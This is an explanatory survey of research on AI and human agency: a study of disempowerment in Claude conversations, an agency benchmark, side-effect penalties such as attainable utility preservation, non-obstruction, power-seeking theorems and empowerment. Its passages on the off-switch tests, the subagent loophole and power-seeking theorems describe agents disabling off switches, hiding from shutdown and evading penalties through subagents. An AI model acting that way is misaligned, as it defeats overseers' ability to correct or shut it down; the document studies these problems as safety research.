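Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Both lead authors list Anthropic as their affiliation. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

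Situational disempowerment differs from loss of agency as Mitelut and colleagues define it, because it concerns outcomes rather than abilities. A prisoner who sees the situation clearly and acts on their own values is not situationally disempowered, but someone whom an assistant has misled about their options is, even if they are free to choose any of them. Losing a skill counts only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation, and so is not disempowered by the loss.

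Since transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, which a Claude model rated from none to severe in each relevant conversation. The study also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

| Type of distortion | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
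|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgements to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and apparently sent them with few or no changes. Some users who sent such messages regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

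These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but with only four levels, random guesses would be that close 62.5% of the time if the ratings were evenly spread. Small errors also matter when an outcome is rare. If the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 for severe distortion of beliefs, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate. But people who regret following advice may never return to say so, and Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low.

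The study's user ratings bear most directly on the premise about approval. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did interactions in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average for interactions that showed signs of actual distortion in value judgements or actions, but the model often identified those cases by the user's regret, so low ratings are unsurprising. The pattern fits the idea that people approve of a harmful influence as long as they don't notice it, but it could also mean that many people like to have someone else decide.

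A system trained on such ratings might learn to produce more of these conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model (the reward model in RLHF). They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to pick the best. The share of disempowering answers changed little. At least on these artificial prompts, the incentive to produce such answers was weaker than the raw ratings suggest, but the training signal also did little to discourage them.

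The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects doesn't fully explain this, because the share also rose within those subjects. But the people who gave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to talk about their problems. The trend therefore doesn't show that the assistant made the same people more dependent.

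### Testing the assistant's side

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants directly instead of observing their users. It defines human agency as the capacity to wilfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment, and it tests six behaviours that should support it. A language model wrote 3,000 candidate queries for each behaviour, and filtering reduced these to 500. A second model scored the assistants' answers, starting from 10 points and deducting for specified faults, with a minimum score of 0. For example, if a student asks for guidance without the solution, an assistant loses 7 points for giving the final answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions.

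| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Mean score of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Weighs an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, against something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
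| Encourage learning | Asks for help without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The value manipulation test is the closest to Mitelut and colleagues' concern, because it measures whether the assistant helps people pursue an unusual value or steers them towards a conventional one. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this test, averaging 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. More capable models didn't reliably do better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

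A low score doesn't necessarily mean that an assistant reduces anyone's agency. An experienced user may prefer a quick answer to a clarifying question, and an adult who asks the assistant to decide may have good reasons. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the answers, and the raters often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, individual raters scored 0.32 against the average of the others. The scoring model scored 0.58 against the human average, but that average combined quite different views. Choosing the deductions involves the same kind of judgement as choosing $f$. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

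### Evidence of lasting effects

Neither study follows the same people over time. *HumanAgencyBench* uses single queries from simulated users, and Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately. They could see someone asking an assistant what to say to a partner, but not whether that person could have written the message alone, then or a year earlier.

Experiments can come closer to establishing causes. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and co-workers in which people wrote with the help of an opinionated language model, and the model's slant shifted the opinions in their texts. But a shift in opinion seen in one text may not last. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) explains that randomised trials can track changes in users' behaviour and psychology while controlling which model they use, and its examples include trials of three and twelve weeks. It also warns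 that people who know researchers are recording their conversations may use a chatbot differently from those using it for their own purposes.

Another approach is to ask people about their experience. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants chatted with an AI companion for a month. Interviewers then gradually revealed how it worked, to see how this changed participants' views of who had been in control. This method helps researchers study whether people notice influence, but it measures only perceived agency. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) argues that researchers need to study both perceived agency and its material effects, and says that the cumulative effects of long-term everyday use remain unclear.

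Some evidence of a lasting loss of ability comes from medicine. Willox and Mouloua (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, describe an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After several months of routine AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in a significantly smaller share of their unassisted procedures than before. Unlike conversation logs, the study measures what people can do unaided. Because it lacked random assignment, however, other changes over the same period could explain some of the decline.

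A similar test in the hall would let people use the assistant for some months, then take it away and compare them with people who never had it. If $\beta$ had fallen from 2 to 1, their chance of finding the right one of three rooms would have dropped from 79% to 58%. The loss might not matter to someone who can always call on the assistant, just as few people miss navigating by the stars, but that person would depend on whoever controls the assistant, which is the kind of dependence Pettit objects to. This test would measure only the loss of skill. To find out whether the assistant had also narrowed people's goals, researchers would have to record what both groups wanted at the start and compare how their wishes changed.

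## Attainable utility and reachability: what an action puts out of reach

Mitelut and colleagues' formula for agency does not specify how to measure what a person can attain. Some candidate measures come from work on a different problem, preventing side effects that nobody thought to forbid. For example, a designer who asks a robot to carry a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its path. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general penalty on actions that put things out of reach.

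One early approach penalised a system for losing the ability to return to its starting state. This protects the vase, but it doesn't work when the task itself is irreversible. Once a robot making an omelette has broken the eggs, it has incurred the full penalty, and any further damage adds nothing to it.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the amount of damage. They define the reachability $R(x; y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ as the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps the system needs if it takes the best route. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the system can never get to has a reachability of 0. The penalty compares the current state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$ and averages the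 losses over all states:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\left(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\right)$$

Because of the maximum with 0, states that become easier to reach don't make up for those that become harder. The system then maximises its task reward minus a multiple of this penalty. With a suitable multiple, the penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the few seconds a robot saves by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs doesn't outweigh the reward for making the omelette.

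One of their tests shows why the average matters. A box blocks the way to a goal, and the system can either push it into a corner or take a slightly longer route and push it to one side. Neither push is fully reversible, because the system ends up on the far side of the box. A penalty for losing the starting state is the same for both, so the system takes the shorter route and pushes the box into the corner. Relative reachability also counts the states in which the box is somewhere else. Pushing the box into the corner puts more of those states out of reach, so the system pushes it to the side.

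### What to compare with

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already identified the choice of baseline as a difficulty for such penalties, because each obvious choice gives the system a reason to behave strangely.

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but the environment also changes when the system does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a sushi restaurant where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the system can no longer reach any state that contains the dish. A system that compares the present with the start therefore has a reason to take the dish away, a behaviour they call interference.

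Comparing the present with what would have happened if the system had never acted avoids the problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose the system earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. Without the system, the vase would have broken, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The system can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, a fault called offsetting.

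A third option, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The system is penalized once for each change, at the time of the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. However, this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the system puts a vase on a belt that later breaks it, the vase is still intact right after the action, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing for that step would not have saved it. The usual remedy is to compare two simulated futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with the system idle from then on in both.

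Even with this remedy, a system may have no incentive to undo harm it causes. Suppose it has to open a door to leave the house, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the door is closed. The system is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door behind it would save the vase but would not reduce the penalty, because the system has already received it. Comparing with a world in which the system never acted would give it a reason to close the door. Closing the door undoes an effect of the system's own action, much as returning the vase to the belt does, so people sometimes want offsetting.

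Doing nothing can also be dangerous. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will crash, so a self-driving car that compares its actions with inaction receives no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define for every task.

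### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with reward functions. Their method, attainable utility preservation or AUP, starts from the worry that designers will specify the wrong reward and need to correct it later. A factory robot that has broken expensive equipment can't do the right job even after somebody corrects its instructions. The designers don't know the correct reward function in advance, so the method protects the system's ability to pursue a set of other reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random. If $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

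$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|$$

Here $Q_i(s, a)$ is the most reward of type $i$ the system could expect after taking action $a$. The system maximises

$$R(s, a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s, a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}$$

The division keeps the result from depending on the size of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the system is. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one reward function per state, except that it counts only losses.

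AUP penalises gains in attainable utility as well as losses, so that the system has less reason to resist correction. Suppose people are about to switch the system off. Once off, it can't earn any kind of reward, so its attainable utility is much higher if it hides than if it does nothing. A penalty on losses alone would allow hiding, but a penalty on any change penalises it heavily. Penalising gains also gives the system less reason to make improvements that people would like.

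### Tests in small worlds and larger ones

Turner and colleagues tested how carefully a system using AUP completes tasks and avoids harm in five gridworlds, small grids in which it moves one square at a time. The possible harms were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, rescuing a vase and then letting it break, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. They also changed one design choice at a time to see which choices mattered.

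| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| AUP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| AUP, compared with never acting | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
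| AUP, penalising losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The failures match the faults of each baseline. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains, so the table is better evidence for those two choices than for reward functions over states.

The successful version of AUP also needed a model of the environment to simulate delayed effects. A version without one disabled the off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the system remains on, and it has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it now gains the system only 1. If the system instead compared disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty would be 250 with the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner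 and colleagues used.

Random reward functions worked surprisingly well. As few as five were enough in the crate test, which suggests an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others. But the five worlds were tiny, and *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) concluded that AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

SafeLife is a test suite based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. A system must build or remove certain patterns, and researchers score its side effects by how much it disturbs green cells unrelated to its task. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained systems with and without AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The only auxiliary reward came from a neural network that compressed the system's observations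 into a single number.

| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without it | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These results show that AUP can work in worlds with billions of states, and that caution doesn't always reduce performance. They also raise questions about why it works. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, the opposite of the pattern in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain this. A crude penalty on any changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, though it earned less reward. With a large enough $\lambda$, the AUP system stopped moving.

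### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, looked for a principle behind these penalties. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the system to do something else in the same place. A robot that breaks the vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore reward the system for its ability to complete an unknown future task, which is to reach a random goal state.

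On its own, this reward leads the system to interfere. For example, a world might have two states, where events lead by default from the first to the second and there is no way back. The system can prevent this move by staying in the first state, which keeps both states reachable. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it will do so unless the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to be the next task. For the same reason, it takes the food in the sushi restaurant.

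Their solution gives the system credit for a future task only to the extent that the task would also have been possible by default. If the system needs $n$ steps to reach a goal from where it is, and would have needed $n'$ steps had it followed the default policy from the start, the value of that goal is

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}$$

After the point when the customer would have eaten the sushi if left alone, $n'$ is infinite for every goal that involves the dish, so the system gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible result, this removes every incentive to interfere.

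The next table shows the average number of harmful acts per run. In the last two columns, the system has to collect coins in a room full of boxes without pushing any box where nobody can retrieve it.

| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Traps the box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
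| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks with a baseline, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the three-coin room, and an agent using the approximation still trapped about one box each time. The tests also left out the vase on the conveyor belt. In deterministic environments, the method gives the same incentives as the relative reachability penalty with never acting as the baseline, and an agent using the discounted version of that penalty had put the vase back on the belt.

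Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers both AUP and a theory of power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the AUP penalty to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts its weight during use to keep harmful outcomes near a chosen rate.

### Whose options count?

All of these penalties measure what the acting system can still do. People appear in them only as part of the environment, like the wind or the conveyor belt. This leads to a serious mistake in the room example.

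Suppose the assistant has three auxiliary rewards, each of which gives 1 for every step the assistant itself spends in a particular room. Unlocking a door, clearing C and entering a room each take one step, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the assistant waits one step and then walks into B, its discounted total is 8.1. If it locks B, it needs an extra step to unlock the door, so the total falls to 7.29. The penalty for locking B is the difference, 0.81. Clearing C brings that room one step closer, so the same arithmetic applies.

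| What the assistant does | Relative reachability penalty | AUP penalty before scaling | Rooms the person can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 0 | A or B |
| Clears C | 0 | 0.81 | A, B or C |
| Locks B and keeps the key | 0.03 | 0.81 | A |
| Locks B and destroys the key | 0.30 | 8.10 | A |

(The reachability penalties average over the three rooms only.) AUP gives the same penalty for clearing C and locking B, although clearing C gives the person a new room and locking B takes away their only alternative. It also penalises destroying the key ten times as much as keeping it, although the person is shut out of B either way. Relative reachability at least distinguishes clearing from locking, but if $\gamma$ is 1, it gives no penalty for the lock, because the assistant can still reach every room.

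With $\lambda = 0.67$, as in the gridworld tests, the scaled AUP penalty for locking B is about 0.02. A task reward of 1 would easily outweigh it.

Measuring the system's own abilities has a reasonable defence. AUP is meant to keep the system useful to people who will later correct its instructions, and as long as they can direct it, they can use whatever abilities it has. Someone who can order the assistant to unlock B loses only a moment. But this puts the person in the position Pettit describes, where every door is open as long as the doorkeeper is friendly. The defence also fails for someone who doesn't know they can ask.

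Adding auxiliary rewards for where the person ends up would help only partly. If the assistant can unlock B and carry the person inside, it can still reach a state where the person is in B. But the person can no longer get there without the assistant's cooperation, and no reward function that the assistant itself maximises can represent that loss directly.

### The subagent problem

A penalty that measures only the system's own abilities also leaves a loophole. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the system could build a subagent, a second system that acts for it.

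Suppose the assistant builds a robot that locks B, guards the door and opens it at once for the assistant but for nobody else. The assistant can enter every room as quickly as before, so all its $Q_i$ values stay the same and it incurs no penalty for the robot's effect on the rooms. Once built, the robot is part of the environment and would keep guarding the door even if the assistant did nothing, so the stepwise inaction baseline includes the locked door. The assistant can collect its task reward while the robot does things the penalty would have prevented the assistant from doing itself.

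The robot does not have to be obedient. If a helpful robot would increase the penalty by making the assistant more powerful, the assistant can design the robot to hold the assistant's own abilities at exactly their previous level. Penalising the construction of robots would not fully fix this, because a system might get the same result by persuading a person or changing a line of code in another program. For a similar reason, the shutdown conditions Holtman lists also cover any agents the system builds.

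A penalty on what the person loses would close this particular loophole, because someone who wants B can't get in whether the assistant or the robot locked the door.

### Non-obstruction

Turner proposed a test of this kind in 2020 under the name non-obstruction. It asks whether switching an AI system on would leave people less able to achieve any of a range of goals. Let $S$ be a set of goals a person might have, and let $\pi_P$ be the policy that person would actually follow with goal $P$. Write $V_P$ for how well the person then achieves $P$. The system is non-obstructive for $S$ if

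$$V_P(\pi_P \mid \text{on}) \ \ge\ V_P(\pi_P \mid \text{off}) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ in } S$$

This test measures the person's abilities, whereas AUP measures the agent's. It also calculates the value of a goal from what the person would actually do, including their mistakes and false beliefs, rather than from the best policy available. The test therefore requires a notion of agency, to determine which goals a person should be able to pursue, and a model of bounded rationality, to predict how well they would pursue them.

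The difference matters if the assistant hangs a sign reading "Locked" on B without locking it. The assistant can still enter B, so its AUP penalty is zero. A person who followed the best policy would walk in, but if the person believes the sign, their chance of reaching B falls to zero. The next table gives the chance that a person, modeled as a Boltzmann chooser with $\beta = 2$, reaches each room if they want it.

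| What the assistant does | A | B | C | Goals it obstructs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays switched off | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | |
| Locks B | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Hangs a false sign on B | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Clears C | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | A and B |
| Clears C and labels the doors, raising β to 2.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | None |

Clearing C fails the test because of the slight losses on A and B, though it would pass for a person who never makes mistakes. With clear labels on the doors, it also passes for the less reliable person, so the test gives the assistant a reason to make choices easier as well as more numerous.

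Still, rejecting C over a loss of nine percentage points seems too strict, when the same action raises the chance for people who want C from zero to 79%. A test that allowed no loss on any goal would rule out much ordinary help. One could allow small losses or add up the gains and losses over all goals, as later measures of human power do, but adding them up lets a system sacrifice one goal for another.

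Some goals also conflict with the test itself. If $S$ contains the goal of living without AI systems, switching one on obstructs that goal whatever the system does. Somebody therefore has to decide which goals to leave out of $S$.

The comparison with "off" avoids the problems of comparing single steps, but its result depends on when the comparison starts. Suppose years of help from an assistant have lowered a person's chance of finding the right one of three rooms alone from 79% to 58%, and the assistant now raises it to 70%. The assistant looks helpful compared with switching it off today, but the person's chance is still nine percentage points lower than if it had never been switched on. This second comparison is fairer but harder to make, because nobody can observe the person who never had the assistant.

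The test also misses some changes in what people want. An assistant that talks someone out of wanting B passes as long as the person could still reach B if they wanted to. In Mitelut and colleagues' experiment, the simulated person likewise kept every option but lost the inclination to use them.

Non-obstruction helps explain why corrigibility is useful. If people can switch a system off and return to roughly where they would have been without it, the system can't leave them much worse off than if it had stayed off, whatever their goals are. But this holds only if they would notice that something was wrong and use the switch, which again depends on the policy they follow in practice.

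### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In the cases so far, a particular action by the assistant has reduced the person's options. Another worry is that many different goals would give a system a reason to gain power, and that it might take this power from people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) aims to make the first part of this worry precise.

They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve a range of goals from there. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over reward functions and $V_R^*(s)$ the value of state $s$ to an agent that follows the best policy for $R$. Then

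$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1 - \gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ V_R^*(s) - R(s) \right]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent in the hall must enter a room on the next step and stay there, and each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With $k$ open rooms, the agent's POWER is the expected value of the best of $k$ draws, which is $k/(k+1)$. This is 0.5 with one room, 0.67 with two, 0.75 with three and 0.95 with twenty. Locking B lowers a person's POWER by 0.17. But POWER is defined for an agent that always finds the best room, so the twenty doors that confuse a real person count as a large gain.

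In these theorems, one state offers at least as many options as another if the futures available from it include a copy of those available from the other, after relabeling the states. Turner and colleagues prove that the first state then has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward functions. Under similar conditions, an action that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions.

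The word "most" has a technical meaning here. Suppose one door in the hall leads only to A, while another leads to a corridor with both B and C. Take any three different rewards and assign them to the rooms in all six possible ways. The best room is B or C in four of the six, so a patient agent should choose the corridor in those four cases and A in the other two. The theorems likewise count the rearrangements of a reward function that favour each option. They don't give the probability that a designer would choose any particular reward function.

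A further result is that agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future tend not to end up in any particular state that they could never leave. Being switched off is usually such a state, and an agent that stays on could end up in many other states. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for most reward functions. For the same reason, an agent in the video game Pac-Man should usually avoid the ghosts, even if its rewards are unrelated to the game's normal score.

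These results apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. They show where such an agent tends to end up, but not always how it gets there. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. They also conjecture that agents who care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

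The last point matters most for people's agency. In the hall, clearing C gives both the assistant and the person easier access to another room, so one can gain power without the other losing it. But if B has a single key, only one of them can hold it. The theorems don't establish how often a powerful system would face the second kind of situation, which is an empirical question.

### From useful to pursued

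Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with most goals, that AI systems will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first claim doesn't imply the second. Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument that AI systems will disempower humanity has to show that they would lack any such restraint.

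He also objects to the counting argument directly. Suppose designers replace the off state with a large network of harmless states that the system can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Either this trick would solve the problem of shutdown, or a sophisticated system would recognize that the sheep-counting states are all much the same and value them accordingly. But if the system values states by what they contain, we can no longer predict much about what it will do from the number of states.

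The same weakness made fifty nearly identical rooms count as fifty options. Counting also ignores the evidence that training is supposed to provide about which states the agent values. Thorstad denies that someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could easily have had the two values reversed, though it is possible in principle. He argues that a capable system with reasonable training is similarly unlikely to have ended up with a random rearrangement of its values.

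The objection shows that the theorems alone don't predict what real systems will do, but it gives less reason to think those systems are safe. Thorstad points out that GPT-4o, when he asked, refused to infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research. However, a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of how it would act. Training can also go wrong systematically, as it does when a system earns approval by making people easier to satisfy.

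Thorstad also mainly criticizes claims about a much larger loss of power than the one in the hall. An assistant might lock B because it is confident that its user wants A and tends to open the wrong door. The user then loses access to the room even if the assistant has no other use for the key.

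## Empowerment: how much a person's actions affect what happens

Attainable utility preservation and relative reachability measure what the assistant can still do, so they can miss what the person loses. Researchers can instead measure the person's empowerment, where an agent's empowerment is the maximum information, in bits, that its actions can carry about future states. Calculating this requires a model of how the world responds to the person's actions, but not a list of goals or a guess about which one the person has.

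### Mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If outcome $x$ has probability $p(x)$, the entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action $A$ and the state $S'$ that follows, it is

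$$I(A; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

Here $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the action.

Suppose rooms A and B are open and the person is equally likely to head for either. Before the person moves, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which room the person will end up in. Seeing which door the person chooses removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the person chooses A nine times out of ten, the mutual information is 0.47 bits, and if they always choose A, it is 0.

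Mutual information therefore depends on the person's habits as well as on the doors. Channel capacity removes the habits by taking the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs could produce. Engineers use it to describe how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) treated the environment as the line, with an agent's next $n$ actions as the input and the resulting state as the output. They called the capacity empowerment:

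$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid s)} I(A_1, \dots, A_n; S_n \mid s)$$

The maximum is only used to score the state $s$, and the agent doesn't have to choose actions with the probabilities that give this maximum. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

| What the assistant does | Rooms the person can end up in | Person's empowerment |
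|---|---|---|
| Waits | 2 | 1 bit |
| Clears C | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Locks B | 1 | 0 |
| Carries the person to A | 1 | 0 |
| Opens up to twenty rooms | 20 | 4.32 bits |

This gives the same ranking as counting the rooms, but each extra room adds less than the one before. The second room adds 1 bit and the twentieth adds 0.07 bits.

Pure noise adds nothing to empowerment. Suppose a turntable behind the two doors sends the person to A or B at random, whichever door they use. The final room has an entropy of 1 bit, but an observer who knows which door they used still has 1 bit of uncertainty, so the difference is 0. With twenty rooms around the turntable, both terms are 4.32 bits and the difference is still 0. If each door instead leads to its own room 90% of the time and to the other room 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits.

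*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes the first term as favouring a large and varied set of future states, and the second as favouring actions with predictable results. Mitelut and colleagues' account of agency combines the same two requirements.

### From the agent's own empowerment to the person's

Researchers first used empowerment to motivate artificial agents that had no particular task. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent in a grid where a key at the end of a hallway gives access to more areas. An agent that seeks states of high empowerment picks up the key and then moves to a central position, from which it can reach many places.

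The same motive would be dangerous in an assistant, because it would give the assistant a reason to take the key to B regardless of how that affected the person. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent. In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics with empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, explain that the proposal combines three empowerment rules, one of which is to keep the human's empowerment high.

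Measuring the person's empowerment fixes two faults of attainable utility preservation. That method gave clearing C and locking B the same penalty, whereas the person's empowerment is 1.58 bits after clearing C and 0 after locking B. It also failed to account for the robot the assistant built to guard B, but the person's empowerment falls to 0 whether the assistant or the robot keeps them out.

It doesn't satisfy Pettit, though. If the person can ask for B and the assistant always unlocks it, asking is an action that leads to B, and the person's empowerment is back to 1 bit. With several people in the hall, somebody also has to decide whose empowerment the assistant should increase, because helping one person can harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies this problem.

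### AvE and the spread of random outcomes

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants with a reward that includes human empowerment:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The first term covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and the coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much empowerment counts.

In Du and colleagues' first test, a simulated person in a grid tried to reach a goal square, but blocks too heavy for the person to move stood in the way. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know the goal. They estimated empowerment by running 1,000 random simulations and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. For comparison, they built assistants that kept a list of possible goals and updated each one's probability as the person moved. They ran 100 trials with the person trapped in a corner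 or in the centre. The step counts in the table are averages over successful trials.

| Assistant | Success from the corner (steps) | Success from the centre (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers it with every square as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
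| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Maximises the spread of final states | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither made progress. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment would have moved the block. But when the list of candidate goals was short and correct, goal inference freed a person in the centre in about half as many steps as empowerment did.

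The last row of the table uses a substitute for empowerment that takes less computation. Counting distinct states makes little sense when positions are continuous, so Du and colleagues simulated random actions from the current state and measured the variance of the final states. They used this measure in a second test with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could modify the player's inputs but was not given the flags' location. At each step, it received a bonus based on the spread of ten random trajectories.

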